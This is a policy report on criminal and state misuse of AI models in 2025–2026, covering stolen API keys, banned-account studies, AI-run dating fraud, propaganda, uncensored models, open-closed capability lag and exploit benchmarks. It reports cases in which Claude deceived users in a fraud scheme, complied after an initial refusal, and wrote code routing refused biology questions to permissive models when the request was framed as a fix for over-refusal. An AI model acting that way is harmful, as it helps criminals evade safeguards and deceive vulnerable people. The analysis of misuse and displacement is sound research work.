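GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. They ran the campaign for a month on stolen access keys, the codes that let a company's software use Claude at that company's expense. They got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including party donor and member records. They then built a dark web search site where anyone could look up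 people linked to the political movement the hacker opposed.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had robbed hotel booking and financial technology companies and tried to get at least $1.5 million for one victim's data. The criminal then broke into an AI company's testing system, stole its keys to several providers' models and used those keys to continue the attacks. Over about four days, they attacked roughly thirty AI companies in a similar way. Their stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic. They tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and all failed.

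Anthropic eventually caught all three, but two of them had already stolen a great deal using Claude, and the third had used stolen keys to attack other companies. In its accounts of these cases, Anthropic mentions no arrests and does not say how long each offender used Claude before it noticed. Late detection does more harm when attacks are fast. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, went from one stolen login code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a provider waits for a person to review the account, the theft may be over, but the provider can still warn the victims, as Anthropic did in the ShinyHunters cases.

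According to Anthropic, the hackers mostly used familiar methods, and Claude did work that would once have taken a team. None of them relied on a kind of attack that was new to defenders. An offender who loses access to Claude therefore needs another model that can do the same work, but it doesn't have to be able to invent new attacks.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic employees, analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. About 67% of the accounts were used to seek help with writing malware. Only 6.5% were used to get Claude's help in moving between computers inside a network the user had broken into, and these accounts had some of the highest risk scores.

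The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three things: how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are getting more help from AI with the riskier parts of their work.

They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The choice of accounts could also matter, since they included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and long sessions with an AI agent leave more detail than a few questions to a chatbot. Even a real increase would not necessarily mean that more dangerous people had arrived, because Claude improved during the year and could have given the same people more help.

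Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), so some users with modest skills were getting substantial help. This matters for displacement because an expert can easily set up an open-weight model, while a beginner may need somebody else to package it first.

The 832 accounts are a small, hand-picked part of the millions that Anthropic banned over roughly the same period, so they don't show how common hacking is on Claude. Anthropic has not broken down its reasons for most of the bans. The study also does not follow anyone after their ban.

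### Why steal access when open models are free?

Several of the hackers stole access to Claude when they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free. The hacktivist and the thief did this, as did the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Criminals also sell stolen keys and logins to resellers, who offer cheap access to Claude and replace each key when it stops working.

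A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, cheated its customers by advertising discounted access to Claude and secretly passing their requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. The scheme worked only because people wanted Claude in particular.

Closed models also power some products that claim to have no restrictions. Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, promised to answer anything. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers at the security company ThreatDown found it was reselling access to Grok.

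Hackers may have stolen keys to closed models because those models were better, and the thief's long search for an unreleased Claude model supports this explanation. But Anthropic points out that thieves can also resell a key, run their attacks at the victim's expense and make the activity look like the victim's. Since a large open-weight model needs expensive computers, some hackers may have wanted the free computing more than the extra ability. Many of the resellers' customers live in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so not all of them are criminals.

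These reports also leave out hackers who went straight to an open-weight model, because a provider can catch only people who use its models. The cases show that some criminals still valued closed models in 2026, but not what share did.

Stolen access is also a form of displacement. A hacker who uses a stolen key to another customer's account avoids identity checks and bans. The AI provider still receives every request, unlike a fertiliser company, which cannot see what a bomb maker does with fertiliser stolen from a farmer. The provider can run its classifiers on the requests and cancel the key. But the account is in the victim's name, so a report to the police would at first identify the wrong person, and the hacker can move to another stolen key.

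This makes the security of customers' keys part of misuse monitoring. In every case Anthropic described, the thieves took the keys from its customers, not from Anthropic. A provider could check its customers thoroughly and still serve a hacker because one of them left a key exposed.

### Scams that need only ordinary writing

Fraud is harder for a provider to recognise than hacking because the individual messages can be harmless. A China-based company, GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human, although about three in four profiles were AI characters run on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

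Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed a serious illness. Its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic banned the company's accounts and alerted other AI developers whose models the company was using. One of those models, though weaker than Claude, was good enough to suggest replies for the real people the company paid to make the apps seem genuine.

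Scammers also use chatbots as translators and office assistants. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two networks that probably operated from Cambodia. One ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Its own records suggest it dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. The other posed as American law firms and offered, for a fee, to recover money people had lost to fraud. Its staff used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages.

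In August 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of another network, in the Cambodian town of Poipet, and blocked it from registering new ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Losing ChatGPT probably does a banned network little harm, because it can translate its messages with almost any other model. The information the provider gets is more useful than the ban, because scammers paste in victims' messages, payment demands and staff reports, which investigators could use to warn victims or trace the people in charge.

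### Propaganda that few people saw

Anthropic's report includes nine propaganda cases, most of which drew little or no genuine response. A French advertising agency, for example, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and hardly anyone reacted to most of those Anthropic identified. Propaganda reached the widest audiences when state media carried it on radio or television.

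A Russian case shows why better text may not matter much in propaganda. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, produced seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different names. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827. A weaker model could probably have written all seven posts with much the same result.

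Two later Russian campaigns also relied heavily on resources other than AI. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one campaign promoted a supposed think tank with a website full of copied academic work, and reached relatively small audiences. The other set up a false research organisation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, did much of the organisation's research themselves.

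Blocking such campaigns may therefore prevent little harm, but detecting them can still be useful. A social network usually notices propaganda after it is posted, while an AI provider may see the plans, target lists and first drafts. Anthropic can then warn the social networks before the campaign reaches an audience. Once the material is online, Anthropic can no longer follow the operation and relies on outside researchers to find out what happened.

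### A campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and images on several websites, and none of that material appeared to come from its models.

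ChatGPT's refusal does not seem to have stopped the campaign or delayed it by more than about two weeks. The campaign had little effect anyway. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The refusal may not explain the low view counts, because the user also reported that social networks had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

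This is the clearest example of displacement in the providers' reports, but nobody knows what replaced ChatGPT. The wider Chinese programme had hundreds of staff and ran open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers. OpenAI does not show that anyone used those models against Takaichi, and the staff could have written the plan themselves. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back to ChatGPT for help with the paperwork.

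For a few other cases, providers give some information about what happened after a ban. The table draws on Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

| Operation | What the provider did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda videos | OpenAI banned an earlier effort | The operation returned to ChatGPT for prompts apparently meant for other companies' models |
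| Political posts in Kenya | OpenAI spotted a repeat offender and told Anthropic | Anthropic found and banned the operation on Claude |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Anthropic banned a person who had used 29 accounts | Anthropic expects new attempts |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Anthropic banned the developer | The finished system kept running on local models |
| Platform serving virus researchers | Anthropic banned the accounts | The operator was back within days |

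Three of the five operations returned to a monitored service or appeared on another. This share probably overstates how often banned users return, since a provider can recognise someone who comes back but usually can't see someone who leaves. The Kenyan case shows that warnings between companies can catch people who move from one closed model to another.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped Claude from helping further with the software but could not remove the code Claude had already written. The finished parts of the system that don't need a language model would have kept working even if nobody had ever released an open-weight one.

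### The market in uncensored models

An uncensored model is one that someone has deliberately modified to remove its training to refuse harmful requests. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. New originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards, as automation made them easier to produce.

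Copies of a deleted original remain under other accounts and on other websites, as happened after Civitai banned models of real people. However, just three accounts produced 52% of the copies. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies may survive elsewhere.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built around uncensored models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Programmers were adding about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Such applications could help the less skilled users in Anthropic's study, who might struggle to set up a model themselves.

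These figures count what people have published, not how many people use it or what harm they do. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and the applications averaged seven stars each (about 11,600 in total), so many of them may have hardly any users. About 41% of the models were small enough to run on a good laptop, and models of that size are far less capable than those that helped hackers in Anthropic's cases.

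Some sellers take advantage of buyers who don't know this. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found dark web sellers charging $60 to $700 for ordinary language models sold as "hacker AI". Leaked code from one service showed that it used an open model from the French developer Mistral, with instructions to act as if it had no restrictions. The service mostly summarised public articles about security, and the automatic hacking features it advertised did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but about 200, or 5%, had paid.

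Other services seem to do more. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus, a service sold by subscription on a hacking forum, can generate malware (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). The sellers present it as an alternative to getting round the safeguards of ChatGPT and Claude, so they evidently expect those safeguards to frustrate some customers. This is modest evidence that refusals hinder hackers, though it comes from an advert.

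Better open-weight models may put sellers of criminal chatbots and stolen keys out of business. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which matched leading American models on some security tests. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy it was to get past the model's safeguards. Another analyst told Axios that attackers who used to buy chatbots or keys could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2. The consultant also said that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen so far was not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

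Forum talk shows interest, which is weaker evidence than an attack traced to a particular open-weight model. But a shift to open-weight models is plausible. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. If so, an open-weight model as good at hacking as the Claude models available in December 2025 would appear between May 2026 and January 2027. Some of the hackers in Anthropic's report may therefore already be able to do the same work without stealing access to Claude.

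### Nobody has followed the banned users

None of these sources tracks a group of banned users to see how many gave up, opened another account, stole access or switched to an open-weight model. Providers could fill part of the gap by publishing how many banned users they catch again and how long each took to return. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could also check how often the same offenders appear at several companies. These figures would still leave out people who switched to models on their own computers, so researchers would also need evidence from seized devices and interviews with offenders.

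Deterrence is even harder to measure. The child abuse forums that ban hosted services show that fear of being traced can change behaviour, but there is no comparable count for hackers, fraudsters or propagandists. Detected misuse could fall because fewer people tried, because more moved elsewhere, or because they got better at hiding.

Most of the evidence also comes from companies with a commercial interest in what it shows. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and their reports make monitoring look valuable and unmonitored models look dangerous. In its report, Anthropic also accuses Chinese competitors, several of which release open-weight models, of copying Claude. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe.

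News articles such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mostly retell Anthropic's account, so they do little to verify it. Independent evidence, including the public posts against Takaichi and Microsoft's work on the hotel attacks, supports some details. Anthropic also reports unflattering facts. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and in another it helped over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. These admissions make the individual cases more credible, but they don't show how much misuse the company missed.

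## Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight model that nearly matched it

Nobody has followed banned users to see where they go, but the release dates of two models show how long a developer can keep a dangerous ability out of general reach. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). On 28 August, 143 days later, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of those skills. Z.ai had delayed the release by two weeks for safety testing.

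Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, code that uses a flaw in a program (a vulnerability) to break in. Few people had the expertise to turn a flaw into a dependable exploit, which limited the number of serious attacks. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, agreed in a June review that the model was a big jump in this ability.

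Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This was the strictest form of know-your-customer check, since Anthropic chose the customers itself.

### Counting the days

Capability lag is the number of days between the release of an open-weight model's weights and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

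By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate made just after a strong release looks unusually short. The lag at launch doesn't show a steady trend across flagship releases. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon Ergo, released in December 2026, 175 days.

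Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166.

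Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open software, estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by about 4.4 months and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore finish tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

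Hacking ability has its own lag. Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared models on two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** AISI used 70 tasks, each testing one skill, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.
- **Cyber ranges.** These are simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier.

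AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) similarly found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models at hacking and six months behind overall. Barry reports a longer lag for the later GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on Epoch's index of hacking tests.

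| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

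Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models lagged closed ones by roughly four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score more than its ability. The private figure may be too high, though, because private testers often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model look worse than it is. An attacker's target is more like a private question, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to misuse.

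Tests also go out of date. When most models score close to the maximum, a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score. Epoch found that this hid much of Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 until harder tests appeared. For a similar reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one fixed set of tests for every period. Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. It narrowed on AISI's hacking tests but has widened since early 2025 across the 17 benchmarks.

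Raschka measures the lag only from closed models that the public can use, which excludes Mythos Preview. The lag would be even longer if measured from the day a developer first trains a model, because companies test models privately before announcing them.

A weaker model may also be much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could buy about 71 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with Claude. More attempts can make up for some lack of ability, but not all of it, since the DeepSeek model did not get as far on the 32-step range as a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier.

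### Fifty exploits against 56

ExploitBench provides the closest comparison between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. It tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, a component of Chrome and several other programs. The Decoder explains that it scores a model's progress in five tiers, and that at the highest tier an attacker could run any command on the target. Mythos Preview reached that tier on 21 flaws, as Anthropic also reports. GPT-5.5 reached it on two, and no other model reached it.

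GLM-5.3 came much closer. In results that Anthropic published on 29 September, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least six successes in more than half of such tests, so luck alone could explain the gap.

This doesn't mean the models were equally good at hacking. ExploitBench came out after Mythos Preview and before GLM-5.3, so Z.ai had time to prepare for tests like it. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on practice hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. If Barry's six-to-seven-month gap is measured from GLM-5.3's August release, the model's average score across Epoch's hacking tests matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview was publicly known. Focused training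 may have helped Z.ai catch up faster in one skill than in the others.

Government testers also found a large improvement. Fasano and colleagues report that on 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

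Carrying out a whole attack takes more than an exploit. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks in which each stage depended on earlier ones. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

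Mythos Preview had meanwhile improved. By May, a newer version had completed AISI's 32-step range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GLM-5.2 had stalled after about the eleventh of the 32 steps. GLM-5.3 was better than GLM-5.2, but the evidence that it matched Mythos Preview is limited to writing exploits.

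Irregular's tests also suggest that some high scores partly reflect what models remember from training. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered. That code sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Closed models also used remembered code. A model that finds a flaw by remembering the original program may do worse on software it has never seen.

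### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch's study of Firefox reduces the memory problem by using updates released after GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends the updated browser to users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox, which has about 200 million users. They gave the model only the information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to work. It built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

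Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal group would also have set-up costs, though it could reuse the set-up for every later version, as Epoch did.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak, and none of the companies that hosted it for Epoch, including Z.ai, blocked the experiments.

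Epoch spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, and they all failed. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But a model that scored well on known flaws in one component of Chrome did not produce a working attack on the current browser, at least with this set-up and budget.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview had done similar work earlier, building eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch counted versions while Anthropic counted fixes, so GLM-5.3's six out of six is not a better result. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 could choose which flaws to use, so a single promising fix might be enough for a version to count as a success.

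### What defenders did with 143 days

AISI calls the lag preparation time, because defenders who have the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers get comparable ones. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing. OpenAI gave defenders early access to its models through a similar programme called Daybreak.

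A discovery makes users safer only after someone has written a fix and the users have installed it, and Anthropic's total of 10,000 doesn't show how many discoveries have reached either stage. Raw counts can also be misleading. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes a case in which people checked 759 program crashes by hand and confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Glasswing's figures are probably much more reliable, because a vulnerability that a defender has reported is stronger evidence than a crash. But the case shows why the number of confirmed and installed fixes would be a better measure.

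How much the interval helped depends on how quickly people update their software, and it is of little use for devices that never get the fix. A browser that updates every week can receive about 20 updates in 143 days. Router software and phone operating systems often take weeks or months to receive a single fix, and KIberblick reports that Epoch was especially worried about them. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects the greatest harm to fall on equipment such as networked cameras and building controls, which owners often lose track of and rarely update.

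Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws may have been only half as long as its lead in exploiting them. According to SecureWorld, GLM-5.2 had already matched it at finding flaws in June, 70 days after Anthropic's announcement.

Fixing many flaws at once also creates a risk, because every published fix gives attackers a clue. In April, Chmura predicted that attacks on known but unfixed vulnerabilities would increase over the following months. The Firefox experiment shows how an open-weight model could cause such an increase. Epoch recommends that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, shorten the wait before users receive them, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

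Restricting Mythos Preview also kept it from most defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should have advanced tools too, rather than a few companies controlling them. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

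One incident supports Z.ai's argument. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, was the victim of a breach that involved OpenAI's models. American closed models declined to help it investigate because of restrictions meant to hinder attackers, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also reports the view that this is overstated. The breach shows that open-weight models can help defenders when other models refuse, but not that this benefit outweighs the help they give attackers.

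### "Black October"

According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published its weights. Later that month, developers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain during this period.

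A vulnerability disclosure reports a flaw rather than an attack, and often means that a defender found the flaw first. AI tools had made finding flaws much easier for everyone, so a sharp rise in disclosures could mean that defenders were making progress, that attackers were, or both.

The table lists the main events from August to October that people have mentioned in this debate, including some outside Black October itself.

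| Event | What happened | Connection to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Security researchers reported an automated attack using open-source AI agents | Possible, but before GLM-5.3's weights came out |
| Breach investigated by Hugging Face | The breach involved OpenAI's models | Defenders used GLM-5.2 to investigate |
| PHP2Shell and GitLab | Critical vulnerabilities became public | Lambert names none |
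| Binance | Hackers were suspected of stealing billions in cryptocurrency | Lambert names none |
| Epoch's Firefox study | Researchers built working attacks | GLM-5.3, in a controlled test |

Even the attack on Taiwan may not have involved an open-weight model. Axios does not report which model the attackers used, and the open-source software that lets an AI agent use tools can also run a closed model. As for Binance, Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts, so another one is weak evidence about AI.

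Epoch's test is therefore the clearest link between GLM-5.3 and an attack on current software. Criminals could still have been using the model undetected. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers leaves no record with a provider, and investigators who find an exploit may be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether a person did.

### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

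In an article on 6 October, Lambert argued that the fears about Mythos Preview had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that had caused the alarm, yet more than a month after its release there was little public sign of harm. Lambert concluded that if Mythos Preview itself had become downloadable in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with hacking incidents rising faster than they already were but not leaping suddenly. He wrote that the prediction that open-weight models would soon cripple essential systems was testable and looked likely to fail.

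The short period weakens this argument. Suppose hackers using GLM-5.3 carried out one serious attack every two months on average. The chance of none in the first 39 days would be 53%. If investigators could link only one in four such attacks to the model, the chance of no reported link by then would be 85%. A quiet September would therefore be unsurprising whether the added risk was zero or fairly serious. It does count against the most extreme predictions, that major attacks would follow within days.

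The August release of GLM-5.3 is also a poor guide to what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. By August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found thousands of flaws. With an April release, attackers would have had the same tool on the first day, before any of that work. The mild aftermath in August may therefore be partly a result of the restriction that Lambert considers less necessary. Nobody can say how large that effect was without knowing how many of the flaws defenders had fixed by August and how many of those fixed flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

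Lambert's critics objected to his account of their predictions, and some said the AI safety community had never forecast a true disaster. In his follow-up of 30 October, Lambert quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which had warned of potentially severe consequences for economies and national security. He found the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable, and said the chaos had so far mostly affected companies running large digital services.

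By then Lambert still largely agreed with the earlier article but was "nervous about it", and noted that he was not a security expert. He now described what was coming as an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He thought the word still suited people who, like him, had already expected AI to bring difficulties, but understated the problem to everyone else. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a new period of instability.

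Lambert used Epoch's Firefox attack to explain why harm may lag behind ability. Besides building the exploit, a criminal would have to set up a website and get people to visit it. Anthropic similarly says that attackers who exploit recently fixed flaws must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. However, criminals already specialised in these other steps, and expertise was scarcest in writing exploits. Removing that obstacle could matter a great deal to a group that can already do the rest.

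In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the main danger is a capable model that criminals can run privately. He thinks most cybercrime isn't held back by a lack of skill at any single task. Such a model could help with many tasks at once, and a few people could supervise teams of AI agents through the stages of a break-in without a provider watching. If he is right, the harm from open-weight models would be more ordinary break-ins, which are harder to count and to trace to a model than one spectacular attack. Withholding the best model would do little to prevent them, since GLM-5.2 was already available in June.

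## Biological weapons: monitoring models and screening DNA orders

A hacker can carry out a whole attack with software, so a good enough open-weight model may provide most of what they lack. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs a laboratory and biological materials, which no model can provide. Governments and companies can therefore intervene at two points. AI providers can control the advice their models give, and companies that make DNA to order can control a physical input by checking each order before shipping it.

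Advice is much harder to contain than synthetic DNA. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't stop it from answering their questions, whereas a DNA company makes each order separately and can refuse any of them.

### Five groups of scientists on Claude

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It believes no company had published evidence of this kind before. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and they reached it by hiding their location or going through resellers. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

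| Research | What Claude's safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones |
| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Let Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and redesigning animal venoms | Mostly did not intervene |
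| Redesigning toxins | Mostly did not intervene |

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had stopped every related exchange, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and told governments and other AI companies.

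The operator came back within days and changed the platform so that it sent more permissive models the biology questions Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic could see that the refused questions went to other models, whereas OpenAI never learned what replaced ChatGPT in the Japanese propaganda case. However, Anthropic doesn't name the models or say whether they were open-weight.

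The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help, far less than its stronger models could have given. The classifiers left the researcher with weaker models but did not stop the work.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It is concerned because of circumstances such as the military institute, the efforts to avoid detection, and an instruction in the toxin case to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports. Each of these could be innocent. A scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude at all, and all five projects could also have led to medicines, vaccines or better warning of outbreaks. But scientists with good intentions can still contribute to a weapons programme. Anthropic points out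 that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought their work was basic or defensive science.

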